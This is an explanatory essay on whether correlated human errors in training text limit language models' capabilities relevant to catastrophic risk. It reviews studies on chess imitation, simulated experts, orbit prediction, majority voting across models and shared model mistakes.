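# Whether correlated human error limits the AI capabilities that matter for catastrophe

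## The argument from shared human error and the reply to it

Large language models, which are programs that produce text, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. Some mistakes in that text are individual slips, but others recur because most people who write about the subject share a false belief. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that models trained on this text will stay near human ability wherever people make the same mistakes. Their opponents answer that models can also learn from results, such as a program crashing or a game ending in a loss, which do not depend on what anyone believes. The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because many arguments that AI could cause a disaster depend on AI outperforming people at certain skills.

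### How developers train a language model

Developers start with imitation training, in which the model learns to predict human-made data, usually the next word of a text. In an example from the essay *Process vs. Product*, developers feed in the words "The capital of France is". The model's internal settings are random at first, so it produces something like "toaster". A procedure then adjusts the settings to make "Paris" more likely and every other word less likely, and repeats this trillions of times on different text. Developers chose this task largely because human writing supplies both the question and the answer, in the enormous quantities that training needs.

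The "right" answer at each step, though, is only the word that a person wrote next. If most writers state a falsehood, training adjusts the model towards it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists errors in the training text among the causes of errors in models.

The model is then trained with rewards. It produces answers, and training makes the well-rewarded kind more likely. The reward is often a human opinion, sometimes just a thumbs up or thumbs down, as Kahn explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). In other cases a program checks the answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries many answers, and training adjusts it towards those the program accepts. A human rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to reward the mistake, but such a belief doesn't affect the reward when a program runs the model's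 code and checks whether it crashes.

### Independent and correlated error

Suppose visitors to a fair guess how many beans a jar holds. Some guess high and some low, for unrelated reasons, and the average lands close to the truth. These unrelated mistakes are called independent errors, and averaging or voting cancels most of them. If the jar has a hidden false bottom, nearly every visitor guesses too high, and the average is too high even with ten thousand guesses. These are correlated errors, which tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them. One source of correlated error is a shared misconception, a false belief held by most of the people whose text a model learns from.

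Counting the beans would give the correct number. The count is a corrective signal, which is information that reveals an error and does not rest on the mistaken belief. A verifier, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, is one kind of corrective signal. A cash machine is a verifier for PINs because it rejects a wrong one however sure the customer is of it. Other verifiers include test suites for programs and software that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

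### The cap argument

With these terms, the argument for a ceiling takes five lines.

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. Averaging over many writers removes only independent errors.
3. Many human errors are correlated.
4. Nothing else in training corrects the correlated errors.
5. So language models stay near human level where people share errors.

Connor Blake gave a bare version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that models learn from human data and that "humans make mistakes and don't have complete understanding of most situations". He found it implausible that text carries enough information for valid predictions about complex or abstract topics. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, similarly described language models on a 2025 podcast as powerful but constrained by human knowledge. "We want to go beyond what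 humans know," he said, as Kahn reports. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) warn that an agent without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem by spirits, and more text from the same period would not have helped it.

The second premise of the cap argument is compatible with a model beating the people it imitates. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that people's answers to the same question vary a great deal, both from person to person and within one person, so a model with that noise removed has a substantial advantage over them. The argument is only that imitation cannot get the model past the errors those people share.

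The evidence for the third premise is decent but mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each pair's errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.827 between fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 under measures that give extreme items less influence.

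However, all three measured agreement between models, while the premise is about people. Models might agree because they learned from the same text, because developers tuned them on similar human ratings, because their designs are alike, or because the answer key is wrong. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct support for the argument. It reports that larger models converge on human-like thinking, including its characteristic biases, rather than simply becoming more rational. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that errors are more correlated among the more accurate models. So it would be unwise to expect the remaining errors to become less correlated as models improve.

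### Is there a ceiling on imitation at all?

Some critics reject the argument even before considering reward. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, observes that people wrote the text on the internet but did not decide everything in it. A scientific paper reports how an experiment came out, and a news story reports what happened that day. To predict such passages well, a model would have to anticipate events that perhaps no human could have. He also distinguishes predicting an error from being prone to it. An actress who can predict a man's mistakes can play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is.

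The point correctly shows that being trained on human text does not imply being unable to exceed humans. But it concerns what the training task rewards, which, as one commenter under the essay noted, tells us little about how well any particular system will perform the task. Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist whom Yudkowsky cites in support, has since founded a company to explore approaches beyond language models, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Someone can consistently believe that prediction has no upper limit in principle and doubt that today's predictors will improve very much.

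*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, posted to LessWrong in April 2023, takes a more careful position than claiming a ceiling at human level. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with broad abilities.) It accepts that language models could in theory exceed human level, but expects pure language modelling to push them there much more weakly than reinforcement learning does. As evidence, it notes that programs that learn chess or Go by predicting human moves end up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by trying to win. It argues that a language model's abilities remain "anchored in human capabilities", because knowing a fact that no human knows, and that has no bearing on how humans think, doesn't help a model predict human text.

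In a related version of the argument, the limit is a "soft cap". Human language is a compressed record of what people found out by observing the world, and a model that trains on it gets the benefit of those findings with little work of its own. To go further, the model has to make its own observations, each of which teaches it much less than a page of human writing did. On this view, models can progress past people, but doing so takes a lot of time and resources. How much must depend on the subject, since a program runs in seconds while a clinical trial can take years.

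### The feedback reply

Proponents of the feedback reply accept the first three premises but reject the fourth for the skills that matter for catastrophe. They argue that these skills come with corrective signals that do not depend on what people believe, and that training can use those signals.

Silver and Sutton, who give the fullest statement of the reply, argue both that imitation limits AI systems and that there is a way past the limit. When experts judge an agent's proposals in advance, they write, the result is usually "an impenetrable ceiling", since the agent cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. They want rewards that measure consequences. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was good provides such a measurement, whereas an expert who judges the cake by its recipe is prejudging it. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system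 that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years, then generated a hundred million more while a formal proving system checked its steps.

Kahn uses a move in Go to show why the source of the reward matters. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the human commentators were sure that the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved key to the win. If AlphaGo had learned from expert approval, the experts might well have trained it not to play that move.

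The LessWrong author who argued for weak pressure agrees that rewards remove the restraint, and considers this bad news. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a follow-up written after OpenAI released its o1 model, argues that reinforcement learning ("RL") "is about solving problems, not mimicking humans", so human level is no longer a significant threshold. The author worries about rewards for solving hard problems, but not about training on human ratings, which they say mostly makes models more helpful.

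None of this establishes that the signals exist for every skill. Silver and Sutton say that earlier reinforcement learning systems excelled at closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones. They thought in 2025 that this was about to change, and they list many signals available in the world, including profit, exam results and energy consumption. But a signal that can be measured is not always the one needed, and people can share a wrong belief about which signal matters.

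Correcting a model's errors also does not always take it beyond human knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the later stages of training reduce some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some people already knew these were false, and developers could draw on their knowledge. Errors that experts also share are a harder test of the feedback reply.

### The skills that risk arguments rely on

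A model's talent for sonnets or medieval history would hardly alter anyone's estimate of catastrophe. The arguments lean on a few skills:

- Finding software flaws: an undiscovered flaw can let an intruder into the computers that run banks, hospitals and power grids.
- Persuasion: people hold the passwords, the money and the authority, and a system that can talk them round has no need to break in.
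- Planning: a harmful project usually takes many steps, and someone or something has to order them and recover when one fails.
- Biological work: a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.
- AI research: a system that improves AI could speed up progress on all the other skills and leave people less time to respond.

Even for these skills, three claims are easy to confuse: that a model shares human errors, that it cannot exceed people, and that it is not dangerous. A model can share many human errors and still exceed people because it makes fewer random slips, draws on more subjects than any one person can, or has been corrected by a verifier in the one subject that matters. A model that never exceeded people could still be dangerous. Thousands of copies of a competent hacker, working day and night, would be a serious problem for any security team. *Language Models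 are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* also says that the path it recommends still "poses significant dangers".

How far the cap argument holds for a given skill depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Which error do people share?
2. What signal could correct it?
3. How much does that signal cover? Coverage is the share of relevant situations in which a corrective signal can show an error. A test suite that tries out an online shop's payments but never its refunds covers only part of the program.
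4. What happened when people built systems for the skill and tried them?

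## A chess model and simulated experts: which errors imitation removes

Chess offers a clean test of which errors imitation can remove, because regular players have ratings that make it easy to check whether a model plays better than the people whose games it copied. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested three models this way, and two of them played better than those people.

### The chess experiment

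The researchers trained three small language models, which they called ChessFormers, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each had 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. A beginner may be rated below 1000 and a strong amateur around 2000.

The models learned chess only by predicting what came next in the text of games, written in the usual notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the rules, a board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

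The results depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a language model chooses moves in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so a blunder with a probability of 10% turns up about one time in ten. Low-temperature sampling makes the model choose its most probable move nearly every time. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

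Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. A weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move still gets the most votes, and low-temperature sampling picks it. The results fit this account, since lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in the average position but by more than 5 in some.

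They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model needs the lower temperature to outscore the best person it learned from. At temperature 1, a perfectly trained model reproduces the average behaviour of those people, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one. The proof assumes that each person is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question.

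The model trained on the strongest players gained nothing, and the researchers hypothesize that this is because stronger players vary less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. To check, they measured how much players' moves differed in common positions, and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose.

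This is plausible, but three models are too few to settle it. The measure shows how much players agree, but not whether they agree on good moves or bad ones, and only agreement on bad moves is correlated error. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, doesn't get much past 1500. Two models with quite different teachers both ended up near that rating.

The paper states that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert could not devise. The models beat the players they learned from, but many people play chess at the models' rating of 1500, and the models did not discover anything new about the game.

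### How much averaging can remove

Some simple mathematics shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose that n people estimate the height of a tower, and that each person's error has two parts: a part that everyone shares and a private part. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, which is its typical squared size, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The shared part then has variance rs² and the private part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by n but does nothing to the shared part:

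variance of the average error = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With 100 judges and no correlation, the variance falls to a hundredth of s². With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 0.307s². Since 1/0.307 is about 3.3, these hundred judges are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more people barely helps:

| Correlation between errors | Independent judges that 100 judges are worth | Limit with endless judges |
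|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even when judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average has less than a third of the variance of a single judge, so a model that averages them can still beat individual people.

Many questions call for a choice rather than a number, and whether the most common answer is right can then depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40% of writers know the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, so each wrong answer gets 6%. The right answer is easily the most common, although most writers are wrong. If the 60% all believe the same wrong answer instead, that answer is the most common, and lowering the temperature makes the model give it more often.

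The usual temperature rule raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the two cases it gives:

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer if errors scatter | Chance of the right answer if everyone shares one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 16% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 2% |

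The model has learned from equally knowledgeable people in both cases. The only difference is whether their mistakes agree.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something very close to this on small models trained from scratch. Each maths problem appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in some versions of the text and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others. At the largest of four main model sizes, models trained with random mistakes solved 52.8% of problems when they gave their most probable answers, compared with 35.5% for models trained with the consistent false rules.

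Part of this gap could arise because probability is divided among different wrong answers. To account for this, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every mistake the procedure could have produced. A model that only copied how often each solution appeared would score 50%. The score was 59% with random mistakes and about 49% with the consistent rule. So the models gave correct solutions modestly more probability than their frequency would predict, but only when the mistakes had no pattern the models could learn. With the consistent rule, the score stayed close to 50% in larger models of up to 3 billion parameters.

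The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. It scored 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The paper withdraws several claims from its first version after better controls undermined them, and it makes no claims about commercial models. It is decent evidence that imitation doesn't remove consistent errors by itself, but only for small models and artificial mathematics.

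### Simulated experts

People differ in what they know as well as in their random slips. Some know about cryptography and others know about law, and a model can learn from both. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up to the chess experiment. They started with a large set of linked facts, such as who holds which job or lives in which country, and replaced the real names with fictional ones so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. They then trained the model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

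The researchers first tested averaging with experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as an individual expert. The researchers made each expert's errors independent, which is the favourable case in the voting example.

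#### Learning from those who write about what they know

Averaging fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know the truth write more about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to write about contracts, so a model that predicts text about contracts will mostly predict what lawyers write.

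This removes an assumption behind the proof that a model needs a low temperature to beat its sources. If some people are more likely than others to answer a given question, the model no longer gives everyone equal weight. For two experts, a and b, the paper shows that a model can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the experts' scores on a question, gₐ and g_b are the chances that each wrote the answer, and E is the average over questions. The expert who is better at a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

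The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, experts wrote nothing about topics they knew nothing about. At the loosest, they still covered a fifth of the facts on those topics and got them all wrong. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own topics. With enough experts, it came close to perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

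That result is impressive, but the experiment may not test the hardest case, in which non-experts share a misconception. The paper uses such misconceptions to motivate the experiment, but it creates false beliefs by swapping in another name of the same kind, such as one country for another, and does not describe making the non-experts agree on the same false name. If their errors still scattered, they were much easier for the experts to outweigh than a popular myth would be.

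Suppose 5% of people know the truth about a topic and the other 95% share one falsehood. For the truth to win the vote, each knowledgeable person has to write more than 19 times as much about the topic as each of the others. That seems easy for the structure of a protein, since hardly anyone else writes about it, but much less likely for a common belief about diet or crime.

Tom Cunningham discusses the same problem in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He notes that a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. The people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience are sometimes the least accurate, so a model that imitates them could do worse than the average person on those topics.

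#### Combining facts from different people

A model can also combine facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization". For example, one expert might know who wrote a book, and another might know where that author was born. Someone who has read both can say where the book's author was born, though neither expert could alone.

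The researchers tested this with questions that required two facts from different experts. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had learned almost all the individual facts. It had also seen 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts. It still answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often appear together. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised accuracy to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, accuracy rose to more than 60%.

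So knowing two facts is not enough to combine them reliably. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of worked combinations in the training text, and Abreu and colleagues point out that individual experts can supply only a limited number. The experts in this experiment also wrote no false statements, so it tests how well a model connects true facts and gives little evidence about what happens when one of the two statements is a common misconception.

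Cunningham gives a mathematical version of the same idea. Anna and Ben have the same three parcels and a balance that shows how much heavier the left side is than the right. Anna puts all three parcels on the left and reads 12 kilograms. She then moves the second parcel to the right and reads 6, so it must weigh 3. Ben also starts with all three on the left, but he moves only the third parcel and reads 8, so it must weigh 2. Neither can predict the reading with the second and third parcels both on the right, but a computer with both sets of notes can calculate that it is 12 − 6 − 4 = 2 kilograms.

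#### Better assumptions and unspoken knowledge

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator could beat people. Three match the simulated experiments: removing noise, drawing on specialists, and combining what different people know (which he calls interpolation). The other two are better priors and tacit knowledge.

Priors are the assumptions a learner brings to the data. Suppose a series of measurements rises and falls in a regular cycle, but people expect each value to be close to the nearest one they have seen. A computer whose prior favors cycles could make better predictions from the same measurements.

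Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot explain. Many people can recognise a good summary but would struggle to write one. Cunningham cites work on a model trained on human ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although it is unclear whether the human writers were trying to meet the same standards. Training on ratings can produce better work than people usually do, but it depends on the raters recognising what is good.

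Cunningham distinguishes between outperforming the average person, the best single person, and whoever is best on each question. A model can achieve the first two by removing noise and drawing on specialists. But if everyone gets a question wrong, there is no specialist to copy, and the model has to find the answer by interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

### When the text records what people saw

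So far, the sources have mostly been people giving answers, but Yudkowsky pointed out that text also records events its writers could not have predicted.

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone who writes "8051, 83, 97" only needs to multiply 83 by 97. To predict what follows 8051, a model has to work out which primes produced it, and this is extremely difficult for very large numbers. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same general point to argue against the idea that a model can't surpass the smartest writers it learns from.

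As in Yudkowsky's other examples, a model rewarded for the right answer won't necessarily find it. He says GPT obviously won't do so for primes of any significant size.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the idea to science. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. He never found the laws of their motion, but Kepler later used his records to show that the planets move in ellipses. MIRI asks the reader to imagine an AI that trains only on text from before 1602 and has to predict each new position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would reward whatever helped the AI predict those positions, including a better theory than Brahe's. Brahe's mistaken ideas about the solar system would not affect the reward, because they had no effect on where Mars was.

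#### Two experiments with orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did something like this on a computer. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it fill in the rest. If it had picked up Newton's law, it should have filled them in correctly. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical formula, which changed depending on the data the researchers used.

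This is evidence that good predictions don't automatically bring good theories. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a model could predict the position of Mars better than Brahe did, since the transformer's predictions were very good. The difference between predicting well and having a good theory would matter to anyone using the model for something new, such as planning a spacecraft's flight.

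Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the outcome depends heavily on the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the models could cope with small errors. These models learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers also restricted the models to the most recent positions, they came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

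This is a good illustration of better priors, since the same kind of record led to different theories under different assumptions. But the researchers already knew Newton's theory, in which the next position depends only on the last two when the time steps are small enough, so a short memory was a natural restriction to try. Scientists facing an unknown law would have to guess which restriction might help, although they could try several.

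MIRI's page makes the fairly modest claim that training on human text is enough, in principle, for an AI to surpass people. MIRI accepts that the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet". It mentions the orbit experiments in one note and adds in another that AI systems had since started to do novel mathematical work.

#### What the record has to contain

The Brahe example works because Brahe wrote down where Mars really was. Other records are much less helpful. If an eighteenth-century doctor bled every patient with a fever and carefully noted who recovered, a model could predict those notes very well without revealing whether bleeding helps, because the doctor never recorded what happened to similar patients who were not bled. More notes from doctors who also bled every fever patient wouldn't solve this.

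Cunningham's mathematical model shows how a computer's answers depend on the observations people record. If one person records everything they have observed, and the computer has the same priors as that person, it will give the same answers, including the same mistakes. If the person records only some of their observations, the computer will generally do worse. If two people write down guesses about every question, rather than only what they have seen, he conjectures that the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had checked.

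Even when the record contains the truth, the wording of a prompt affects whether the model draws on it. Cunningham compares asking a model where Venus will be on June 16 with giving it the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" to complete. Suppose astronomers have the wrong theory but record accurate positions, and the model has found the real pattern. The model is likely to answer the question as the astronomers would, because that is what people write after such a question. It should complete the sentence with the position it expects someone to have seen.

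This is a thought experiment, and Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people through better priors. Someone would also have to suspect that the usual answer was wrong before trying the other wording. And many important questions have no such wording. An astronomer can record where Venus is tonight, but nobody has yet observed how a new fifty-year plan turns out.

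## Polling language models when no answer can be checked

When nobody can check an answer, one option is to ask many models, or one model many times, and take the majority answer. This should work well when their errors are independent. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with language models and found no consistent benefit. This result is the strongest evidence so far for the cap argument.

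### The voting experiment

The researchers used five models that anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. The researchers counted each model's votes separately and also pooled the votes of all five, which gave 125 per question.

Every question had two possible answers, such as yes and no. There were 100 factual questions, 100 about whether an everyday scenario made sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test designed to be hard for AI. The table shows the percentage each model got right at temperature 1, first with a single answer and then with the majority answer from 25 tries.

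| Model | Factual | Common sense | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 → 61 | not reported | 53 → 54 | 27 → 29 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 50 → 49 | 10 → 12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 49 → 45 | 12 → 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 50 → 50 | 28 → 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 52 → 52 | 21 → 20 |

Voting helped GPT-oss-20B on factual questions but made little difference in most other cases. With only 100 questions in a set, the voting scores are uncertain by 7 to 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

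The large falls on common-sense questions are strange. A vote can lose more than 20 points only if the model is fairly evenly split on many questions, and then the winning answer should often change from one batch of 25 to the next. Yet when the researchers changed the temperature, the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of these cases. Some of the fall may come from how they scored the answers.

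### Why each voting rule fails

Majority voting makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A majority vote over 25 answers will be right about 85% of the time on the first question and 15% on the second, so average accuracy is 50% with or without voting. Voting helps only if the model favors the right answer on more questions than it favors a wrong one.

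The five models' answers were positively correlated, so pooling them often just added votes for the same mistake. Pooling different models could help if some tend toward the right answer when others don't.

Two other rules used the confidence that models reported on a scale from 0 to 100. One took the most confident answer, and the other gave confident answers more weight. These rules would work if models were more confident when they were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and about as closely related to agreement between answers. A fourth rule gave more weight to answers that the models expected to be popular. The models predicted popularity well, but if most of them share a mistake, this rule gives it even more weight.

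The most ingenious rule chooses the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose a crowd has to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of the crowd say yes, and they expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the truth, but they also know that it is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is then:

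0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it. The minority wins because it knows the answer and expects most people to get it wrong.

The researchers found that language models rarely contain such a minority. This is not surprising when all 25 answers come from one model, since they draw on the same knowledge. An answer that differs from the rest is more likely to reflect random variation than better knowledge.

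On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right only about 20% of the time. On the other sets, reversing the rule did no better than chance. The results for individual models don't support the claim, in an appendix to the paper, that the rule produced large gains on the exam. The rule scored between 8% and 29%, about as badly as majority voting.

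### How much the experiment shows

Some of these results are weaker evidence for correlated error than they look. The 35 exam questions come from a collection whose makers kept questions that AI models had failed. A model that fails a yes-or-no question has chosen the only wrong answer, so other models with similar training will probably score below 50% on yes-or-no questions selected this way. The models' very low scores therefore reflect both how the questions were selected and how the models answer questions.

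Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard the forecasts as the clearest negative result, because voting should have helped if the models had any useful knowledge among them. But single answers were right only about half the time. If the models had no useful information about these events, voting would have failed even if their errors were completely independent. The result shows that voting didn't create knowledge, but not that shared mistakes were the reason. It also covers only these models and 100 questions, and other evidence on AI forecasting is more favourable.

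Yes-or-no questions are in one important way the least favourable setting for voting, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being split among several, though the researchers describe them as the most favourable.

The paper's data on mathematics show that wrong answers are more scattered on some problem sets than on others. On a set called MATH, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of each model's wrong answers. On AIME, a school competition with whole-number answers, it made up 20% to 63%. The paper accepts that voting has worked in mathematics before, and attributes this to the availability of verifiers. Scattered errors probably helped too, since a simple majority vote doesn't use a verifier.

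### How often models share a mistake

Larger studies give better evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

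Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often, but the higher correlation among accurate models remained after the researchers accounted for these similarities. This could be partly because a larger share of the questions that accurate models get "wrong" have mistaken answer keys. Even so, it would be risky to assume that accurate models from different companies give independent answers.

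Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. The same study used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the grading model had given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

The voting experiment used only open models, but there is some evidence that closed ones behave similarly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on the same 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimated that they would have matched on about 38% of the 14 by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Claude Opus 4.7 it was too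 uncertain to rule out chance. The samples are tiny, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

Ding's main study was much larger, with 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. Agreement between a model's repeated answers predicted whether the majority was right, but too weakly to be a good basis for trusting an answer. Agreement was most misleading for the largest model. On 77% of the results for science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, yet the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases.

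#### The Colombian law test

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* offers a more practical test of voting because it pooled answers from 15 fairly recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 305 four-option questions, the majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, because models that fail usually fail in the same way.

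This conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right only about 75% of the time, so the vote was a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But it did miss many answers that the best model got right.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and takes this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But this is almost no evidence of what the models know, because fifteen independent random guesses would include the right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

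The 87% agreement among failing models is more informative, although it may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Not all the failures were misconceptions, either. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, or to a court ruling from after their training. One had an answer option that contradicted itself.

### Are these human errors?

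Models can also agree for reasons other than shared human beliefs. To test this, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, and people have no beliefs about which letter goes with a random string, yet some pairs of models made choices that correlated at up to 0.35.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' measure already subtracts the agreement that would arise if two models tended to choose the same letter regardless of the string. So the models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in the string. The researchers attribute this to similar designs and built-in tendencies, which is reasonable, but models could also have picked up the same tendencies from the same training text. Either way, the result shows that some agreement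 between models doesn't come from shared misconceptions.

Other errors look distinctly human. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, provide the detailed evidence for the claim that stronger models make more human-like mistakes. They used problems like this one:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
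- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In earlier research, 60% of people wrongly said yes. John could have the queen and another player the jack, while Sally also has a king. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), a forerunner of the study, suggests that people make this kind of mistake because they treat the first statement as a question about which situation they are in. The next statement seems to answer it, so they forget the other possibility.

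Richardson and colleagues implemented this theory in software and generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They wrote the problems as stories, such as one about an alchemist studying strange substances, so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. They then gave the problems to 38 models and checked the answers with a logic program.

Models that users rated higher were no better at these problems overall, but a larger share of their mistakes were ones the theory predicts for people (a correlation of 0.36). The order of the statements also affected the models' answers, as it does people's. When the researchers reversed the order, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had committed the fallacy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 50% of those on which it had done so.

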